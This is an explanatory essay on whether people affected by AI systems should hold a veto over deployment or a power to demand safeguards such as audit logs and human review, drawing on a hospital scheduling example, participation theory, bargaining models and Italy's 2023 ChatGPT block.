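# The power to demand AI safeguards as well as to block AI deployments

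## What it means to block an AI system and to demand a safeguard

Banks, employers, hospitals and governments use AI systems to make or inform decisions about people, and those people can sometimes stop a system from being used. For example, a union can refuse a new tool, a regulator can withhold approval, or a court can order a company to switch a system off. A *power to block*, or veto, is the ability to stop a system from going into use or to force its withdrawal. A *power to demand* is the ability to require a specific safeguard in a system that goes ahead, or at least to require that someone with authority rule on the request. People can hold either power without the other.

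HCA Healthcare, an American hospital company, launched a scheduling platform named Timpani at nine sites in 2023, and credits it with saving nurse managers hundreds of hours. According to the American Medical Association's *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care*, nearly 80 of the company's hospitals use the software, which forecasts staffing needs and draws up schedules based on expected patient demand, staff skills and individual preferences. *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) reported complaints from nurses at several locations about staffing and ignored shift preferences. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of several real ones, who spends a week looking for anyone on staff able to override the scheduler, then turns up for a shift she had asked not to work. Her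 story illustrates the complaint but doesn't show how common it is.

Suppose another hospital plans to buy software of this kind. The company that builds it is the *developer*, and the hospital that uses it is the *deployer*. HCA is both because it built Timpani itself. An *affected party* is anyone whose interests the system affects, whether as a user, worker, subject of a decision or member of the public. That includes the nurses, as well as patients, who never see the scheduler but depend on how many nurses are on the ward.

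A power to block would let the nurses keep the scheduling software out. A manager would continue to draw up the shifts by hand, and any problems with the old schedule would remain. A patients' council with a veto could also block the software if it feared there would be too few nurses at night. A power to demand safeguards would let the nurses accept the software on the condition that somebody on every shift has the authority to overrule it, or that it records each preference it sets aside. The patients might insist only on a minimum number of nurses per ward.

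Which power is more useful depends on the objection. If a hospital's scheduling software ignores nurses' preferences, a safeguard might fix that while the hospital keeps the software. But better records would not satisfy a nurse who thinks that a person who knows the staff should assign shifts. Only a veto would meet that objection. *Democratizing AI*, Gilman's review of evidence from fields such as anti-poverty and environmental policy, found that public input can lead to concrete improvements to a programme or to the rejection of one that the community did not support.

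A veto lets its holder choose between two outcomes, the system as proposed and no system. A demand adds an outcome that the deployer did not propose. In practice, the two powers overlap. A demand can be so expensive to meet that it works as a veto, and a credible veto can produce safeguards, since a hospital that fears losing its software has a reason to bargain. *Conditional approval* combines the two powers by permitting deployment only while stated safeguards are in place. If the hospital later drops the override, it must stop using the software.

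### The safeguards people ask for

A *safeguard* is a feature or procedure that makes an AI system safer or easier to hold to account. Five safeguards come up often.

An *audit log* records what a system did so that others can check it later. At the hospital, it would hold each draft schedule, each request for a day off that the software did not grant, and each change a manager made by hand. Nurses who suspect that the same few people always get the weekends could then check the log instead of relying on memory.

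*Refusal behaviour* is the set of requests that a model declines because someone trained or configured it to. A familiar example is a chatbot that will not help build a weapon. An AI scheduler could likewise decline a manager's request to schedule two nurses on a ward where the agreed minimum is four.

An *explanation* is an account given to the person concerned of how a system's output led to a decision. A nurse might learn that she was assigned the Saturday night shift because the two colleagues with the same intensive-care training were on leave, but she still has to work it.

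*Human review* is reconsideration of an automated decision by a person with authority to change it. The authority matters because a colleague without it could not have helped Susan, who spent a week looking for somebody to override the scheduler.

*Interpretability access* is permission for outsiders to examine a model's internal workings as well as its outputs. For example, a specialist working for the nurses could test whether the forecasting model relies on individual sick-leave records. This safeguard suits models that learn from data, but reading the rules is enough when a scheduler follows fixed written ones.

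The hospital can't supply all five safeguards alone. It can appoint a reviewer tomorrow, but it can't give anyone access to the model's internals unless the developer agrees, and it may not be able to change what the software declines to do. A nurse who takes her demand to the deployer may therefore be told, truthfully, that the deployer can't meet it. The safeguards also depend on each other, since a reviewer with no log to consult mostly has to guess.

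### How strong a demand can be

"The nurses can ask for a log" is ambiguous because the demand can have any of four strengths, which differ in what the hospital must do next.

| Strength of the demand | What the hospital must do | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| A request the hospital may ignore | Nothing | The hospital |
| A request the hospital must answer | Reply, ideally with reasons and by a deadline | The hospital |
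| A request on which a third party rules | Put its case and obey the ruling | An arbitrator, regulator or court |
| A request that binds the hospital | Provide the log | The nurses |

Strictly speaking, only a right to a ruling and a right to bind the deployer are powers to demand. A right to an answer is not, but it is more useful than it looks, because a written refusal gives the nurses a reason they can dispute, show to a journalist or bring to the next round of pay talks.

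The value of a right to a ruling depends on the test the arbitrator applies. An arbitrator who asks whether a log is technically possible will decide differently from one who asks whether it is worth the money. Delay favors the hospital if the software runs while the arbitrator decides, and the nurses if it must stay off until the ruling.

Binding requests are the strongest position within their scope, which is usually a list negotiated or enacted beforehand. A contract might entitle nurses to the log without covering the model's internals. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) reports on a contract with AI protections at Allegheny General Hospital.

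Blocking a system and demanding a safeguard both differ from a duty that the law imposes without anyone asking. If a statute requires every hospital to keep logs, the hospital must keep them even if no nurse has heard of the statute. That protects people who would never ask, such as a sedated patient or a new hire afraid of the ward manager. But legislators choose the safeguard in advance and for everyone, so the nurses on a particular ward can't adapt it to their own problems. A nurse who reports the hospital for breaking such a law is seeking enforcement of a duty the hospital already has to her. A legal right to an explanation on request belongs with the demands, because the hospital doesn't have to explain anything until somebody asks.

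### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scale of public influence comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme to renew poor neighbourhoods. Her 1969 paper, *Ladder of Citizen Participation*, described how little influence participation often gave citizens and set out eight rungs, ordered by how far citizens determine the result.

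In the hospital, Arnstein's rungs would look roughly like this. At the bottom is manipulation, where the hospital puts nurses on a committee only so that it can list their names in the announcement. Next is therapy, a resilience workshop for nurses who dislike the new shifts. Arnstein classed both as non-participation. Above them she put three rungs of tokenism: informing (an email to all staff), consultation (a survey) and placation (two hand-picked nurses on a board of twelve, who can advise but not decide). Real power begins at partnership, where a joint committee runs the scheduler under rules that neither side can change alone. Under delegated power the nurses hold most of the seats, and under citizen control they run the scheduling themselves.

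The ladder has lasted because it makes empty participation easy to recognise, but it ranks only how much power people have, not whether they can use it to block plans or to shape them. In one of Arnstein's examples, Philadelphia asked community leaders to endorse its 400-page application for Model Cities money, and they threatened to protest against it unless they got time to propose changes. They then rewrote the section on citizen participation, and the city sent their version to Washington word for word. Under the new terms, the residents' organisation, the Area Wide Council, could initiate its own plans. It also had a veto, because no plan could go to the city council until the two sides had negotiated their differences. Arnstein placed both powers on the partnership rung, but placed another citizen veto one rung higher, under delegated power. The rung alone therefore does not show whether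 residents could propose plans, refuse them, or both.

People can also shape a programme from very low on the ladder. In Denver, planners assumed that residents whom local shopkeepers overcharged needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein gives this example under consultation, a rung where planners are free to ignore what residents say. It is a reason not to dismiss weak demands, but the good outcome depended entirely on the planners' willingness to listen.

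In the attitude surveys Arnstein described, poor mothers repeatedly said they most wanted small playgrounds. She thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free prepaid health insurance was an option. People can refuse a proposal if they understand it, but to demand something better they also need to know what else is possible. For example, a nurse who has never heard of audit logs won't ask for one.

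The ladder also has no rung for a ruling by an outsider. Arnstein described two sides, citizens and powerholders, and came closest to including an umpire when she mentioned "mechanisms for resolving impasses" under partnership. She acknowledged that this was simplified, writing that reality might have 150 rungs and that neither side was a single bloc. The hospital has the same complication, since patients may want more nurses on Sundays than want to work then.

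Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, called Arnstein's ladder "obsolete and defective" as an analytic tool, partly because it mixes a description of influence with approval of it, even though a consultative role is the right one in some settings. Fung proposed asking separately who takes part, how they communicate and decide, and how much authority they have. The authority scale runs from none, through swaying public opinion and giving advice, to joint government and direct control. Tritter and McCallum (2006), writing about health care in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, argued that Arnstein's sole emphasis on power ignores the different kinds of knowledge that patients and professionals bring. Both criticisms are fair, but neither distinguishes the power to stop a decision from the power to shape it.

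The ladder's best-developed AI version doesn't distinguish blocking a system from demanding a safeguard either. *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) reduces the ladder to four tiers, from consumers who can fill in a feedback form, through company and government control, up to citizen assemblies that oversee deployment and audits. These tiers again sort arrangements by who is in charge. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis on AI in city planning, comes closer to the distinction because it lists entitlements such as disclosure, documentation and a right to contest decisions, and keeps "bright-line prohibitions" under a separate heading.

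### What 80 participatory AI projects let people decide

People seem to get little of either power when AI researchers set out to involve them. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the AI policy site of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, cites a review of 80 "participatory AI initiatives", most of which only consulted people on narrow details. The essay doesn't name the review, but the number and the finding match *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed 80 research papers.

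Delgado and colleagues searched computing conference proceedings for papers that described both the design of an AI system and the use of participatory methods. Two of the researchers coded each paper on why people took part, what was open to discussion, who was involved and how. They sorted the answers along a range from consulting people to letting them own the process. The team also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors about what had constrained them.

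All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, which could include how the system explained its outputs. Eight let them influence the model itself: its type, the data features it used, what it optimised or where it drew the line between classifications. Eight involved people to shape the system's scope and purpose. None let them rule out AI. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects, and community members were involved throughout in only three. One interviewee said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Of the 68 projects that collected preferences through surveys, interviews and similar methods, 57 did so once.

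At the hospital, this would mean asking nurses how the schedule should look on their phones while someone else decided what the software should minimise. Participants came closest to influencing a safeguard in the case of explanations, but even there they gave design input, which is much weaker than the power to demand an explanation.

The zero may partly reflect how the papers were selected. The projects were defined as AI projects from the start, so a community that turned AI down at the first meeting was unlikely to appear in the sample. The search also covered computing venues, which would not include union contracts or court orders. The counts are good evidence about participatory design research up to 2023, but little evidence about what people win by law or by bargaining.

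According to the OECD essay, whose author has done fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, control of a system tends to return to whoever built or commissioned it once the design phase ends, even though the system keeps changing with new data and updates. A nurse who helped design the scheduler's screens in spring would usually have no say over an update in autumn. The author's team is trying a different arrangement in Malawi, where community councils are meant to oversee data practices, model updates and deployment decisions for a voice-based crisis reporting service. The experiment is at an early stage, and the cost of meetings, translation and payments to participants already exceeds a typical AI development budget.

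## The case for and against a power to demand

Whoever designs an AI system usually also decides what the people affected by it can vote on. Economists call this *agenda-setting*, which means choosing the proposal that others may only accept or reject. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much the agenda-setter gains from that position.

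In their model, officials who run a public service propose a budget, and residents vote yes or no. The officials want the largest budget that will pass. If the residents vote no, a fall-back set by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget. Residents can't choose the budget they would like best, because they can vote only on the one the officials propose.

Suppose a resident wants the local schools to spend $10 million and minds overspending as much as underspending. If the fall-back, the budget that applies when voters reject the officials' proposal, is $8 million, she will accept anything up to $12 million. If the fall-back is zero, she will accept up to $20 million to keep the schools open. She wants the same budget in both cases, but the worse fall-back lets the officials ask for $8 million more.

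Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing this in Oregon. State law let each school district spend a certain sum without a vote, and that sum grew by 6% a year from a base that reflected the district's spending in 1916. Many districts had a base so low that they could spend almost nothing without voter approval. The model predicts that these districts would have larger school budgets than otherwise similar ones.

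The model assumes a single majority vote and officials who know what every voter wants. A deployer facing one veto holder has a simpler problem because it only has to satisfy that party, but the fall-back matters in the same way.

### A worked example

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example has four options for its scheduling software. The invented scores below show how much the hospital and its nurses gain or lose under each option, compared with keeping the old schedule.

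| Outcome | Hospital | Nurses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare system | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| Logs and human review | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Full safeguards | 1 | 4 | 5 |

If the nurses have no power, the hospital installs the bare system. If they have only a veto, they will reject the bare system, because −6 is worse than 0. The hospital has no reason to offer full safeguards when something cheaper will pass, so it offers logs and human review, which the nurses accept because they gain 1.

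With a binding demand, the nurses write the proposal, and now the hospital must take it or leave it. The nurses ask for full safeguards and get 4. The hospital still gains 1, so it goes ahead.

The demand leaves the nurses 3 points better off and the hospital 6 points worse off, so the total falls from 8 to 5. Adding the scores assumes that a point means the same to a hospital company as to a nurse, which is debatable. The two sides could also avoid the loss by trading, for example if the nurses settled for logs and human review in exchange for weekend pay worth 4 points. The hospital would then have 3 and the nurses 5, and both would be better off than with full safeguards. But the nurses' extra pay would not help the patients who would have benefited from the full safeguards.

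Now suppose the bare system is worth 0.5 to the nurses, perhaps because it ends last-minute phone calls asking them to cover a shift. The hospital knows they would rather have it than not, so a threat to veto it isn't credible. The hospital proposes the bare system and keeps its 10 points. The veto wins the nurses nothing, while a demand would still win them 4. The demand also reduces the total by more than before, from 10.5 to 5.

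Suppose instead that the nurses object to automated scheduling itself, so that even full safeguards leave them at −2 and anything less is worse. A demand can then get them −2 at best, and only a veto keeps them at zero.

### How each power can turn into the other

Nurses with an unlimited power to demand could insist on a scheduler that never gives anyone an unwanted shift. Nobody can build that for a ward that is open all night, so the hospital would have to give up the software. The hospital would also give it up if the nurses demanded any safeguard that lowers its payoff by more than the 10 points it gains from the bare system.

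An unlimited power to demand therefore includes a veto. To separate the two, a law or contract has to limit what people can demand, either with a list of safeguards or with a test such as whether a measure is "reasonably practicable". The limit protects the hospital from impossible demands, but it also removes the nurses' only protection when full safeguards leave them at −2.

A credible veto also gives its holder some power to demand safeguards. The nurses in the original example got logs and human review this way. Regulators have used temporary bans similarly, as with Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the bans on Grok.

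How much a veto holder can win depends on whether it can stick to a refusal. The nurses could announce that they will accept only full safeguards. If the hospital believes them, it will agree, since 1 is better than 0. But once the hospital offers logs and human review, the nurses would lose a point by refusing, so the hospital may doubt that they will. A union could make the threat more believable by having its members vote on minimum terms beforehand, so its negotiators have no authority to accept less.

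The veto also gets stronger if the hospital can make another offer. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) examines an agenda-setter who keeps revising a proposal until voters approve it. It builds on the Coase conjecture, an idea about monopolists whose customers wait for the price to fall. In bargaining over a price, a veto holder compares today's offer with both the status quo and the better offers she expects later, so a nurse who expects the hospital to return next month with better terms has a reason to say no today. The single-offer example therefore probably understates what a veto is worth against a deployer in a hurry.

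### The case for a veto

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which examines the military and surveillance use of AI research, argues that AI governance lacks a formal power to stop projects. Researchers already write ethics statements, impact assessments and model cards (short documents describing a model's uses and limits), but none of these gives anyone the authority to halt a project. The paperwork can even make matters worse through what the paper calls laundering, where a committee records that it considered the danger, its members feel they have done their duty, and the project continues unchanged.

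Its remedy is a veto over the transfer and deployment of research. Thresholds set in advance, such as a credible risk of surveillance aimed at marginalised groups, would trigger the veto. There would also be appeals and protection against retaliation. Representatives of the people under surveillance would sit on the committees and have as much power as the technical experts.

The paper supports the proposal with a small mathematical model. In a chain of *n* organisations, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is α^(*n*−1)/*n*, where α is the chance that each additional organisation coordinates with the rest. With the paper's default values of six organisations and α = 0.95, that share is about 13%. A binding veto raises it to 100%, but only by assumption, and one could make the same assumption about a binding order to install a safeguard. The model therefore supports binding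 powers over advisory ones, but it doesn't favour vetoes over demands.

The paper's precedents also combine refusal with conditions, and in each case the power to refuse gives people a reason to take the conditions seriously. Institutional review boards, the committees that approve medical research on people, can stop a study before it begins, but they also monitor approved studies and require corrections. Export licences restrict the buyer to a stated use and subject the exporter to audits. Sahoo and colleagues propose similar terms for universities, which could license a facial recognition tool on the condition that they may audit how the buyer uses it.

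Other writers on refusal worry that safeguards make systems that should not exist seem respectable. The best-known version of this argument is a satire, *A Mulching Proposal* (2019), in which a company grinds elderly people into food. It selects people with few social connections and uses computer vision to pick out those who look over 60. The paper audits the selection algorithm for fairness, accountability and transparency and improves it on all three, but the company still turns people into food.

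A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), applies the joke to language models that developers try to align with many groups' values at once. Its fictional product lets each society choose whom to grind up, based on its own preferences. The paper satirizes the belief that consulting enough people can make any system acceptable. In the hospital example, consultation can't make the system acceptable to the nurses if even full safeguards leave them at −2.

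Many policies let governments use an algorithm as long as a person can oversee or override it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that such oversight does not reliably prevent harm. The policies therefore give officials and the public a "false sense of security" and let agencies adopt flawed algorithms without answering for the results.

This is a serious problem for a power to demand, because human review is one of the safeguards people most often ask for. Suppose the hospital's reviewer is a busy manager who approves every schedule unread. The nurses accepted a system they thought was worth 1 to them, but they got something close to the bare system, which is worth −6. They would also find it harder to complain, since the hospital can point to the review they asked for. The paper allows that human oversight might be a reasonable compromise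 if it worked. The nurses would do better to demand evidence that it works, such as a test of how many deliberately planted bad schedules the reviewer catches.

Even when people are consulted early, they can rarely refuse a system. Sharvari Bondre, in an essay for the Technical University of Munich's ethics institute, argues that funding, careers and deadlines all depend on delivering a product, which makes it hard for a project to end in "don't build this". Her example is a job placement service run by Danish municipalities. Data scientists arrived planning to build algorithms that profiled individual job seekers, but the caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions within the organisation. Adding an audit log or explanations to the profiling tool would not have addressed the problem the caseworkers saw.

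### The case for demands

People who depend on a service usually have too much to lose by blocking it. If a local hospital will close a ward unless it automates its scheduling, a patient who relies on that ward will never use her veto. As Romer and Rosenthal's model predicts, the worse the result of a veto would be for her, the more the hospital can impose on her. The people who most need a service therefore have the weakest vetoes. With a power to demand safeguards, they wouldn't have to risk losing the service.

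The same problem affects opt-outs, which are vetoes that people exercise only for themselves. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes regulators choosing between letting people opt out and giving them strong safeguards. A customer who opts out of a bank's AI loan assessment has to go without the loan unless the bank has a clerk who can assess it instead. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, argue that medicine, finance and the courts now rely on AI so heavily that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of it. To the extent that they are right, safeguards are the only protection an individual has left.

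A veto is also weak because its holder may be able to use it only once. Suppose the nurses approve the scheduler because it comes with logs and human review. Six months later the hospital stops keeping logs and the reviewer leaves. The nurses are back at −6, and their veto over the original purchase can't help them. A continuing power to demand would let them ask for the logs again.

Even a veto over every update may protect the nurses less than it seems to. If the developer has stopped supporting the old version, they must choose between the update and no software. By then the hospital may also have dismissed the staff who drew up schedules by hand. If switching the software off would now be worth −8 points to the nurses, they will accept even the bare system, which is worth −6.

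Giving the veto to several groups who vote by majority creates a further problem. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies an agenda-setter who can make a series of proposals, adapting each to the result of the last vote. It proves that, under conditions that hold in many settings with a wide range of possible policies, the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting policy, even if the voters foresee this. Each proposal needs only a majority, which can be a different one each time. A hospital could win over the doctors and patients for one change and the doctors and nurses for the next. A single group with its own veto over each change is safer, as long as it can keep the current version by saying no.

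To deal with changes of this sort, the rules for cities in Mushkani's thesis combine vetoes with demands. If a city wants to use a system for a new purpose or on a new population, it must ask the public for authorisation again. It also may not buy a system it can't inspect, which matters because people can only object to a change of use if they can find out about it. Nor may the city use data collected for audits to punish people without separate authorisation. A hospital needs a similar rule. Otherwise, it could take the log that nurses demanded and use it to discipline those who often turn down shifts.

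Demands can also help the deployer. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Scandinavian workers in the 1970s set up democratic processes to influence automation at work instead of simply resisting it. The workers resisted the machines less because they had a say in how employers introduced them. But strong unions and legal protections gave their employers good reasons to listen, so the example is weak evidence of what would happen if workers made the same requests without that backing.

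### Do affected parties know enough?

A common objection is that nurses and patients don't understand AI well enough to decide which safeguards it needs. Some of their requests will certainly be useless. But a veto holder needs expertise too, because she has to judge whether a proposal is any good.

*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) shows what can happen when a responder can block a policy but can't demand one. In its example, a proposer privately knows of several workable policies and picks one, which the responder can accept or reject. A policy worth *x* to the proposer is worth 2 − *x* to the responder. The average value of *x* is 1, so a policy chosen at random would benefit both on average.

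If the responder can never evaluate what the proposer offers, he picks the policy with the highest *x* rather than one at random. With three policies to choose from, the highest *x* averages 1.83, which leaves the responder 0.17, so she should accept. With four, it averages 2.08, which leaves her −0.08, so she should reject the proposal without knowing anything else about it.

The results are more surprising when the responder can sometimes judge the proposal. With eight policies and a one-in-four chance that she can judge it, the proposer puts forward a policy that benefits both sides about 84% of the time. The responder still rejects most proposals that she can't evaluate, and only 34% pass overall. The average payoffs are 0.58 for him and 0.10 for her. If he could commit to proposing only policies that benefit both, the payoffs would be 1.47 for him and 0.53 for her.

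Lack of expertise is therefore a reason to give affected parties more information, and it is at least as strong an argument against a bare veto as against a power to demand. Ali and colleagues find that both sides can gain when the responder is more likely to be informed, mainly because she approves more of the good proposals. A hospital that lets the nurses' specialist inspect its software might get it approved sooner. The hospital could also let the nurses choose among several versions. In the model, a broad enough range of options helps both sides, but a narrow range can make approval even less likely.

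Affected parties also have knowledge that developers lack. A nurse knows which shifts need two people with intensive-care training, even if she doesn't know how a forecasting model works. This knowledge is most useful for systems built for a particular workplace. Elmqvist and colleagues concede that the money and scale involved in training the largest general-purpose models make it unrealistic for any community to take part. For those models, affected parties would need to rely on specialists or on a public body with the resources to inspect them.

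### Who pays, and who speaks for whom?

Because the hospital pays for the safeguards, the nurses have little reason to keep the cost down. In the example, their demand reduces the total from 8 to 5. Giving the final decision to an arbitrator could prevent this. An arbitrator who wanted the highest total would order logs and human review and reject full safeguards. But the nurses could already use a veto to get logs and human review.

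The arbitrator matters more when the bare system is worth 0.5 to the nurses and their veto is useless. The bare system then has the highest total, 10.5, so an arbitrator who looked only at totals would order no safeguards. To help people who depend on a service, the arbitrator has to consider who gets the benefits as well as how large they are. Supporters of a power to demand therefore can't rely on efficiency alone and have to defend that judgement about fairness.

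Another objection is that the people who speak for an affected group often don't resemble it. Bondre notes that educated, tech-savvy participants tend to dominate participatory AI projects because they are easier to reach. A nurses' representative who works days might give up protections for the night shift. An unrepresentative spokesman can use a demand to impose a safeguard that few people want, but that is usually easier to reverse than a veto that deprives everybody of a useful system.

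Better representation would help, but it would not solve the whole problem. Maas and Moreno Inglés favour involving representative groups instead of trying to include everyone. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that a majority may fail to recognise a threat that falls mainly on a marginalised group. For example, if a scheduler keeps giving the night shifts to the ward's two single parents, the other thirty nurses may be happy with it.

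Cohen and Suzor therefore want people outside a company's own consultations to be able to challenge its decisions. They argue that this requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and independent sources of information. An organised group can also split the fee of a specialist whom none of its members could afford alone. For the two single parents, the simplest protection would be a right to make a demand themselves, without persuading the other nurses first.

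### Should elected governments decide instead?

Some critics would leave these decisions to elected legislatures, which can weigh the interests of nurses, patients and taxpayers together and whose members can be voted out. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, arguing that this would duplicate existing institutions, use up resources in ways that cause injustice, and create its own moral blind spots. He would prefer to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

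According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, one of Himmelreich's main arguments is that democratic participation is expensive, so it needs a justification, such as the need to legitimise coercive power, and AI creates no new coercion. For example, a court that uses an algorithm was coercive before it had one. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because nobody can live a normal life in a modern society without being subject to it.

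Their reply works better for some systems than for others. Someone who dislikes a recipe chatbot can stop using it, but a nurse can't choose a different scheduler without changing jobs, and a defendant can't choose a different court. The case for a power to demand is therefore strongest where leaving is hardest, which is also where a veto tends to be weakest.

Himmelreich's objections are weaker against a power to demand than against mass participation. People would use the power only when they had a problem, so nobody would need to consult the whole public about every system. A legislature could create the power and set its limits, and an agency could rule on each request. That arrangement might even make administration more democratic, as he wants. It would also address problems specific to one ward, which a general statute can miss.

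*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) describes eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though it accepts that democratising AI may still have drawbacks. The remaining legislative objection is about equality, since a well-organised union might win safeguards that unorganised patients never get.

### Who counts as affected?

The usual justification for giving nurses or patients any of these powers is the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This explains why the hospital shouldn't decide alone, but is much less helpful for deciding who else should take part.

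The scheduler affects the managers who want it, the engineers who sell it, the nurses, the patients and their families, agency nurses who may lose shifts, and the taxpayers who fund the hospital. For a chatbot that people use worldwide, the list would be very long. The stakes also vary widely, and it would be odd to give a taxpayer who saves a few cents the same say as a patient on an understaffed ward.

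The principle is also circular. It requires the hospital to know who is affected before anyone decides, but who is affected depends on the decision, since agency nurses lose work only if the hospital installs the software. The hospital could avoid this problem by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, but that would exclude almost nobody.

A narrower rule, the *all-subjected principle*, includes only people who have to obey a decision. It would include the nurses, who must work the shifts they get, but not the patients, even though a badly staffed ward could kill them. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines "legitimate stakeholders" as groups whose welfare, rights, institutional role, expertise or accountability a system's decision materially affects. That definition includes the patients and probably excludes the taxpayer, but somebody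 still has to decide what counts as material.

A mistake about which groups should have a say does more damage when those groups can veto systems than when they can demand safeguards. If ten groups each had a veto and an independent 10% chance of using it, only about 35% of systems would avoid a veto. Demands don't automatically block a system, but they can conflict. For example, nurses might want the log to name every manager who changes a schedule, and managers might object for privacy reasons.

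An arbitrator can hear both sides before deciding, and can listen to anyone with a plausible interest without giving them all equal weight. Letting in somebody with no real stake only wastes some time. A power to bind the hospital directly leaves less room for error, because the hospital has to know in advance whose demands it must obey. The simplest solution is to give the power to people whose status is easy to check, such as employees or registered patients. That would exclude an agency nurse who works on the ward twice a month, even though the software assigns her shifts too.

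## Regulators that block first and then set conditions

Most people affected by an AI system cannot block it, but a regulator may be able to do so on their behalf. In 2023 an order from Italy's data protection authority took ChatGPT offline in the country until its developer, OpenAI, added safeguards. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, and restored access after X agreed to safety measures.

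Cases like these tend to go through six steps:

1. People complain, or a problem makes the news.
2. A regulator temporarily blocks the system.
3. The regulator tells the company which safeguards it wants.
4. The company commits to them, or reports that it has installed them.
5. The regulator lifts the block.
6. The regulator monitors the company and can block the system again.

A blocked company loses users every day that its service is offline, so it has a reason to settle. The regulator's threat is also more credible than the nurses' threat in the hospital example, because the system is already off.

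People whose data OpenAI used can't choose the safeguards or stop the regulator from settling for less than they want. They also can't keep the service without safeguards if they would prefer that. Italians who used ChatGPT at work lost it for about four weeks, whether or not they agreed with the order.

### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. The Italian authority, the Garante, opened a case on its own initiative after reading press reports, according to the decision that ended its investigation, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024).

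The Garante soon raised concerns beyond the bug. It suspected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training its models on that data. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about real people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages even though it required them to be at least 13.

On 30 March the Garante's president issued an emergency order under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The order required OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to report on its response, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The order did not ban ChatGPT itself, but OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

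OpenAI and the Garante took less than two weeks to agree on terms for lifting the block. OpenAI offered to meet on 3 April, its executives spoke to the Garante's board by video on 5 April, and over the next two days the company wrote to offer cooperation and ask for an end to the block. On 11 April the board set nine conditions. The order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), mentions these contacts but no consultation with users or anyone else whose data OpenAI had collected.

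OpenAI had to meet seven of the conditions by 30 April, and the Garante would suspend the block once OpenAI had met them. The other two had later deadlines. The table combines overlapping conditions.

| Condition | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the use of personal data in training, and show users this notice before they sign up | 30 April | Published a notice and linked to it from the home, login and sign-up pages |
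| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Cited "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require consent |
| Let users and non-users object to the use of their data in training | 30 April | Added online forms |
| Correct false personal data, or erase it if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Offered erasure and said it was still looking into correction |
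| Exclude minors on the basis of the age they give | 30 April | Excluded under-13s, but admitted those aged 13 to 17 who said a parent had agreed |
| Verify users' ages | Plan by 31 May, in use by 30 September | Chose an outside company to do the checks on 29 September |
| Run a public information campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper items without the Garante's agreement |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI applied many of the changes across Europe, and ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) adds that some of the new information also went to people outside Europe. The Italian block therefore helped people in countries that had not blocked ChatGPT. A block is most likely to have this effect when the safeguard is easy to extend to other countries,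 as a privacy notice is.

Some of the safeguards were weaker than the conditions suggest. A ten-year-old could get past the age gate by typing an earlier date of birth, and a fifteen-year-old only had to say that a parent had agreed. According to ThePrint, people who objected to the use of their data had to fill in a form asking for detailed personal information and for prompts showing that ChatGPT had processed their data.

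The two conditions with later deadlines caused more trouble. For the information campaign, OpenAI's chief technology officer gave an interview to the newspaper *La Repubblica*, and the company placed notices in the print editions of two papers on a single day. It also published a web page and offered to make an educational video with the Garante. The Garante objected that it had not agreed to any of this, and in June it said OpenAI's revised plans fell below expectations.

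In May OpenAI sent the Garante five possible methods for checking users' ages. The Garante replied that the company had to choose for itself. In September OpenAI picked Yoti, a British firm that can check an identity document or estimate a person's age from a selfie. The selfie estimates are off by an average of 1.79 years, which makes it hard to tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old.

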